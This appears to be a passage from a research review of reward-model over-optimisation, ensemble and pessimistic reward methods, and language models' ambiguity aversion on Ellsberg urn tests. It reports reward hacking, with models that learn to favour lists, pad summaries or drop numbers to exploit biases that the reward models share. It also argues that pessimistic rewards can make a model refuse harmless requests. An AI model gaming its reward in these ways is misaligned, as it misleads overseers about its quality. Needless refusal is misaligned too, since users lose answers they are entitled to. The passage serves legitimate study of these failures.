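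*Over-optimisation* occurs when the true quality of the answers falls while their scores keep rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model instead of people, both to label the training comparisons for smaller reward models and to judge the results. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declines.

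### Three ways to combine reward models

Suppose two reward models give an answer scores of 1 and 5. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining such scores:

- **Mean:** 3. A precise agent that gave each reward model equal weight would use this.
- **Minimum:** 1. Coste and colleagues call this worst-case optimisation.
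- **Mean less a penalty for disagreement:** 3 − λ × 4, where 4 is the variance of the scores and the designer chooses λ. They call this uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

If both models give another answer a score of 2, that answer ranks below the disputed one under the mean and above it under the minimum. Under the penalty, it ranks below the disputed answer when λ is 0.1 and above it when λ is 0.5.

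Taking the minimum score makes sense only if the models measure reward from the same zero. If one model's scores were all 100 lower, it would predict people's choices equally well, but the minimum would always come from that model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) deal with this by training every model to keep its average score close to zero.

Taking the minimum separately for each answer is also more pessimistic than applying maximin to the reward models as a set. Suppose model X scores two answers 3 and 1, model Y scores them 1 and 3, and both score a third answer 1.5. The third answer has the highest minimum, 1.5, but a language model that gave each of the first two answers half the time would average 2 under either reward model. When the minimum is taken separately, a different reward model can in effect be right about each answer, much as the delivery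 drone could meet a headwind in both directions under the rectangular set.

### A soft minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Let p be a probability distribution over an answer's true reward, such as a half on each of the two scores. An imaginary adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The answer's effective reward, R, is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

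R = min over Q of { E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q, p) }

To find the minimum, let Z = E_p(e^(−r/β)), and let Q\* be the distribution that gives each reward a probability of p(r) × e^(−r/β) / Z. For any Q, the definition of KL divergence then gives:

E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q, p) = β × KL(Q, Q\*) − β ln Z

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q\*, which leaves:

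R = −β ln E_p(e^(−r/β))

With scores of 1 and 5 and β = 1, the adversary puts 98% of the probability on the lower score, and R is about 1.7. With β = 10, the penalty for distorting the probabilities is larger, and R is 2.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty is small, and R is 1.07. R approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum score as β shrinks towards zero.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The disagreement penalty can be too pessimistic when the scores don't follow a normal distribution. With scores of 1 and 5 and β = 0.5, it gives −1, which is below both scores, while the exact formula gives 1.3.

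As with the KL sets used to train robots, a benefit from the soft minimum would not show that designers need imprecise beliefs, because for a fixed β a risk-averse agent with precise beliefs would rank the answers the same way.

Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they stress that the formula can be no more reliable than the distribution it starts from. With five reward models, the estimate of the variance typically has an error of about 71%. They also use the same β for the adversary and for the drift penalty, although they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and could have different values of β.

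### What ensembles fixed

Coste and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether ensembles reduce over-optimisation in language models. They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some tests they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree.

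With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, selecting answers by the ensemble's mean score led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum score or a penalty for disagreement did not. This comparison is a fair test of pessimism because all three methods used the same five reward models.

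In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. When Coste and colleagues added a small drift penalty, with a weight of 0.01, both methods eliminated it without making the answers noticeably worse. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers considerably worse. Pessimism therefore worked better here than the drift penalty alone, although the main measure of quality was the score from the model that had supplied the training labels.

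### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs differed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

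This diversity helped. When a single reward model selected the best of N summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when selection used the mean score of an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with the mean of an ensemble from five runs. Using the minimum score was worse than the alternatives overall, though slightly better than the mean for smaller models on this task.

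But the ensembles did not stop reward hacking when all the reward models made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons, where raters had shown no preference for lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

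They measured these effects with the mean, but taking the minimum would not expose a flaw that all the reward models share either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes independent errors as an ensemble grows, but that a shared bias remains and the language model learns to give the answers it favors. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by pushing answers far from the training comparisons, where the reward models may all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. The image classifiers failed in a similar way when they were more certain about breast scans than about the blood cells they had trained on.

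Ensembles that use less computation may share more errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models. The single model needs much less computation, but its three outputs depend on the same internal features, so they would probably miss the same flaws.

Other ways of estimating uncertainty haven't clearly solved the problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two methods that use a single network. No method was consistently best, and the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models tended to be overconfident. The study measured how well the estimates predicted people's preferences, not whether they prevented reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

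### Pessimism compared with a drift penalty

A designer can also search for the most pessimistic reward model that fits the data, instead of relying on random seeds to produce a varied set. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PET. A language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that answer's score relative to a typical answer's, while also fitting the reward model to the human comparisons. Repeating this removes high scores that the comparisons don't support.

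Xu and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise online posts, with and without PET and the drift penalty. A larger language model judged how often its summaries beat those written by people:

| Reward model | Drift penalty | Win rate | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
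| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that occurred with the ordinary reward model, even though the language model drifted a long way. But the simple drift penalty also prevented it, and the win rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points. Using both gave a lower win rate than using either alone, which suggests that the combination was too cautious. PET had a clearer advantage when the task was to continue film reviews positively, scoring 98.3% for positive sentiment compared with 91.8% for the drift penalty.

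*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each answer into a short internal description and tries to keep only the information that predicts people's preferences. Its drift penalty, IBL, grows as an answer's description moves away from those of the starting model's answers. The language model can therefore change its wording freely as long as the descriptions stay close. Miao and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism about unfamiliar answers.

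The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their answers. Each cell below gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won, then the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Rival | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Drift penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama 2 | Ensemble minimum | 45.5 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 14.9 |
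| Mistral | Drift penalty | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Mistral | Ensemble minimum | 61.9 / 14.3 | 62.2 / 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Drift penalty | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Ensemble minimum | 50.2 / 16.3 | 57.6 / 13.3 |
| Llama 3 | Drift penalty | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Llama 3 | Ensemble minimum | 37.8 / 20.9 | 55.7 / 10.7 |

InfoRM with IBL beat both other methods in every test. On helpfulness, it beat the ensemble minimum by less than it beat the drift penalty, and on harmlessness by more, which suggests that the minimum did better than the penalty on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. That comparison is indirect, and the ensembles presumably had no drift penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found they needed. By the same indirect measure, the minimum did better than the mean with Llama 2 and worse with Mistral.

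Part of InfoRM's advantage came from its better reward model, which beat the ensembles on all four language models even without IBL or any other drift penalty. But on harmlessness prompts, an ordinary reward model with a drift penalty slightly outperformed InfoRM alone for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Penalizing unfamiliar answers was therefore most useful on harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was most common.

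### Choosing among many answers

Developers can also apply pessimism after training, when a system writes several answers and chooses one. In ordinary best-of-N selection, a larger N gives the system more good answers to choose from but also more chances to pick one that the reward model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) separates the two effects by limiting how strongly the reward influences the choice. An answer's probability rises in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold. An answer whose reward is 10 above the threshold is therefore 10 times as likely as an equally common answer 1 above it, compared with about 8,100 times as likely under the usual KL penalty with β = 1.

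In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that method too conservative and instead lower the scores of individual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract its error from the reward to penalize such answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a word problem about laundry near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom.

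The experiment used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. The small network trained only on answers to school maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of N, then at N = 512:

| Test | Reward alone | Reward less penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
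| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the damage from a large N in all three tests, which checked correctness exactly and so give stronger evidence than another model's ratings would. But on the two harder tests, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward at all. Much of the benefit there came from avoiding a bad reward model rather than from using its uncertain scores carefully. Preferring typical answers would also work poorly when the typical answer is wrong.

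### The distance between reward and safety

None of these experiments measured how often a system did serious harm. Coste and colleagues mainly measured scores from a larger reward model. Xu and colleagues relied largely on other language models as judges, as did Miao and colleagues. Yu and colleagues counted correct answers. They expect their method to work for safety too, but they did not test this.

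An automatic judge can share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, one trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and one not trained on them, and found more reward hacking with the second. Human raters would avoid this problem, but they can prefer a confident, well-written answer that contains a dangerous mistake.

Singha (2026) did count bad behaviour directly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, but not in language models. The method gives less weight to rewards when an agent's value estimates disagree or when human ratings vary. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated robots, where programs supplied the "human" ratings. Singha assumes that large reward errors come with high uncertainty. The lists and overlong summaries are counterexamples, because the reward models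 agreed about them.

Pessimism may also make a language model refuse harmless requests. Suppose both reward models score a polite refusal at 2, but one scores a detailed answer at 1 and the other at 5. A precise agent that used the mean would give the detailed answer, which averages 3. When β is 1, the detailed answer has an effective reward of only 1.7, so the pessimistic system refuses. If the request was harmless, the user loses a useful answer.

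Needless caution can also come from the reward model itself. Miao and colleagues list excessive caution as a form of reward hacking, along with irrelevant and repetitive answers. Their method reduced the share of answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking, but that share combines all these faults. To find out whether pessimism causes needless refusals, researchers would have to count refusals of harmless requests separately from refusals of dangerous ones.

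Average scores are especially uninformative about rare disasters. If a language model gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of 10,000, replacing every such answer with a safe one can change its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. That is far smaller than the differences in these experiments, even though those few answers might do more harm than all the others combined.

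## Ambiguity aversion observed in language models

Tuning a language model with pessimistic rewards doesn't give it a credal set of its own. But ordinary language models, which nobody designed to be imprecise agents, often make the same choices as ambiguity-averse people when researchers ask them about Ellsberg's urns. If those answers reflect a general attitude that makes models more careful, developers may already have some of the benefit that supporters of imprecise agents hope for.

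### Choices between urns

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put the two-urn problem to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model chose between the known and unknown urns for a bet that paid $20 on red, then for one that paid $20 on black. All four models chose the known urn for both bets in all 100 of their responses.

People are less uniform. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 Ellsberg experiments in which the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59%. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) also found that people differ considerably in how well expected utility and rival theories fit their choices.

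But 59% is a share of people, whereas 100% is a share of one model's answers to one prompt. A person who answered the same question 100 times might also choose the known urn every time. A model that always gave the most common human answer would also score 100%, even though only 59% of people give that answer. The repetitions show that each model answers this question consistently, but they don't show how it would treat other ambiguous choices.

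GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, a bet that people commonly turn down, so these models were not cautious about everything.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had smaller open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families choose between an urn with a known mix of balls and one with an unknown mix. Only drawing a red ball won the prize, and the researchers varied the prize and the order of the urns. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral.

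The order of the urns could also have affected Bini and colleagues' results, because their prompt always listed the known urn first. But order is unlikely to explain the results fully, since most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested preferred the known urn in either position.

Tak and colleagues studied one Qwen model most closely. When it reasoned before answering, it valued gambles with known probabilities at almost exactly their expected payoff. It also showed little aversion to losses. It therefore resembles the maximin agent in Soares's drawer example, which avoids gambles with unknown odds but takes large risks when the odds are known.

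Tak and colleagues also tried to induce sadness, which tends to reduce ambiguity aversion in people. When prompted to express sadness, this Qwen model chose the known urn slightly more often. When the researchers instead added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations, it chose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. A larger Qwen model behaved erratically.

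The prompts may have produced role-play rather than a change in attitude. In one transcript, the smaller Qwen model was told to express anger and to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an angry person might not care about the money and answered "Indifferent".

### Charging for the known urn

Both urn tests offered equal prizes and no way to express indifference. A precise agent that gives red and black equal chances in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns, so it can pick the known one every time without violating expected utility theory. In Tak and colleagues' test, an agent that put the chance of red in the unknown urn at 0.49 would also always choose the known urn, because it never had to bet on black.

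Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, acknowledges a similar problem in an experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose among two to four urn gambles with prizes of up to $3, about 300 times at each of five temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Helzner assumed that the probability of choosing gamble a depends on its expected utility U(a) as follows, where the sum covers every gamble on offer:

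P(a) = e^(αU(a)) / sum of e^(αU(b)) over all gambles b

A higher α means choices follow expected utility more closely. For GPT-4o, the estimate of α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. If two gambles differed in utility by 0.05, the chance of choosing the better one would fall from 99.6% to 93%. Claude's results showed no clear trend.

Helzner warns that these estimates reveal nothing about ambiguity aversion, because the method cannot separate it from pessimistic beliefs or random choice.

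A better test would make avoiding ambiguity costly. Suppose the known urn's prize falls to $18 while the unknown urn still pays $20. A bet on the known urn is then worth $9 on average, whichever colour wins.

| Agent | Equal prizes of $20 | Known urn pays $18 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, chance of red 0.5 | Indifferent | Unknown urn for both colours |
| Precise, chance of red 0.4 | Known for red, unknown for black | Known for red, unknown for black |
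| Maximin, chance of red 0.3 to 0.7 | Known urn for both colours | Known urn for both colours |
| Precise, expects a 0.4 chance for whichever colour it bets on | Known urn for both colours | Known urn for both colours |

The last agent suspects that someone has rigged the urn against it, much as Al-Najjar and Weinstein think wary human subjects do. Experimenters could address this suspicion by stating in the prompt that the urn was sealed before the bets were proposed. They could then measure how ambiguity-averse the model is by further lowering the known urn's prize. The maximin agent in the table would switch urns once that prize fell below $12.

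### Copying what people do

The models' training data probably include Ellsberg's examples along with the usual human answers. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) studies how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human choices, but it covers loss aversion and preferences between currencies, not ambiguity.

One experiment gave language models a description of a fictitious study in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, then offered the models the same lotteries. Qwen weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains when the people in the study avoided losses, and about 0.94 times as heavily when they sought gains. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were about 1.26 and 1.07. It made almost no difference whether the study supposedly had 43 participants or 10,583.

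Describing loss aversion as a bias didn't stop GPT-4o from copying it. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion, the model weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times when it read no paper. However, the prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, so it may simply have been following instructions.

Bini and colleagues found something similar when they told models to act as rational investors. Adding a summary of well-known research on human biases reduced the share of rational answers to questions about risk by 29 percentage points.

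These experiments show that models copy behaviour described in a prompt, which is only indirect evidence that they reproduce Ellsberg answers from their training data. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's test with two invented currencies of equal value, 37.5% of simulated participants followed people's preference for one currency when doing so cost nothing, but only 17% did when it halved their expected payoff. This suggests another reason to test models on versions of Ellsberg's problem in which choosing the known urn lowers the expected payoff, since in the standard version a model can copy the usual answer without losing anything.

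Researchers could also use problems that don't resemble the original. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, a gamble that people will pay only a modest amount to play even though its expected payoff is infinite. It changes the structure of the decision to test whether a model evaluates risk coherently or only gives a human-looking answer. For ambiguity, a test could replace the urns with two suppliers, one known to deliver on time in half of cases and one with no track record.

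### Words instead of numbers

A stable attitude should also stay the same when the wording changes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested seven models on 35 pairs of gambles, sampling each choice 256 times. They first found the percentage each model treated as equivalent to each phrase, such as "likely" or "very unlikely". They then replaced the numerical probabilities in the gambles with the closest matching phrases.

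When phrases replaced numerical probabilities, most models' attitudes to risk changed little. But their estimated loss aversion and the weight they gave to different probabilities changed considerably, even though the phrases were supposed to mean the same as the numbers. Larger models were more stable, though not completely. Two models chose too irregularly for the researchers' theory to describe their choices well, even when the probabilities were given as numbers.

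Ambiguity aversion could produce some of these changes. Suppose a maximin agent takes "likely" to mean anything from 60% to 90%. It treats a likely win as a 60% chance and a likely loss as a 90% chance. Wang and colleagues matched phrases to percentages using only wins, so they would match this agent's "likely" to 60%. The agent would then seem to become more averse to losses when "likely" replaced "60%".

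The changes in the models' choices showed no interpretable pattern, which suggests the choices were unstable rather than consistently ambiguity-averse. The open models ran with reasoning turned off, and the others were told not to calculate expected values, so models that reason freely may be more stable.

The models' consistent answers to the standard urn question could reflect a stable attitude toward ambiguity, but imitation and sensitivity to wording are at least as plausible on present evidence.

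### Whether it makes agents safer

An imitated preference could still make a model safer if it carried over to real tasks, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. Urn questions also state which probabilities are unknown, whereas an agent about to run an unfamiliar command has to notice for itself that it doesn't know what will happen.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or declined contracts after estimating their own chance of success. Their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates, and the researchers used those decisions to calculate each model's risk aversion. The analysis treats each estimate as a single probability, so it doesn't measure ambiguity aversion.

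In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents report how uncertain they are at each step of tasks whose instructions are sometimes incomplete. This could show whether agents ask for clarification when they need it. But precise agents also ask for help, so asking isn't by itself evidence of ambiguity aversion.

It is also unclear whether any deployed system uses an explicit imprecise decision rule. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) apply explicit rules to language models' output in tutoring and peer review, but the rules are Bayesian or risk-averse. They find that these rules can improve the output but need careful implementation when ambiguity is high.

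A study could fill the gap by measuring a model's ambiguity aversion with varied choices that require giving something up, then giving the same model tasks that include an irreversible step. Suppose the step gains 10 if it works and loses 100 if it fails, and declining is worth 0. The model would learn in some runs that the probability of failure is exactly 8%, and in others only that it is between 1% and 15%.

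| Agent | Exactly 8% | Between 1% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, uses the midpoint | Acts (1.2) | Acts (1.2) |
| Risk-averse, uses the midpoint and counts the loss as 250 | Declines (−10.8) | Declines (−10.8) |
| Maximin | Acts (1.2) | Declines (−6.5) |

An ambiguity-averse agent would decline more often when it had only the range. The researchers would also need tasks like the electricity grid example, where doing nothing has the more ambiguous outcome. In those tasks, ambiguity aversion should make the agent more willing to take drastic action, while a general reluctance to act should not.

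Researchers could test whether ambiguity aversion affects safety by increasing or reducing it in one model, through training or by changing the model's internal activations, and counting harmful steps, requests for clarification and completed tasks. Using one model is better than comparing several, because a more capable model might both answer urn questions differently and make fewer mistakes. Another group of runs would use the unmodified model with instructions to assume a 15% chance of failure whenever it was given only a range of probabilities. If those runs were as safe as the ones with increased ambiguity aversion, a pessimistic estimate would be enough. The study would need about 1,100 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful runs from 4% to 2%.
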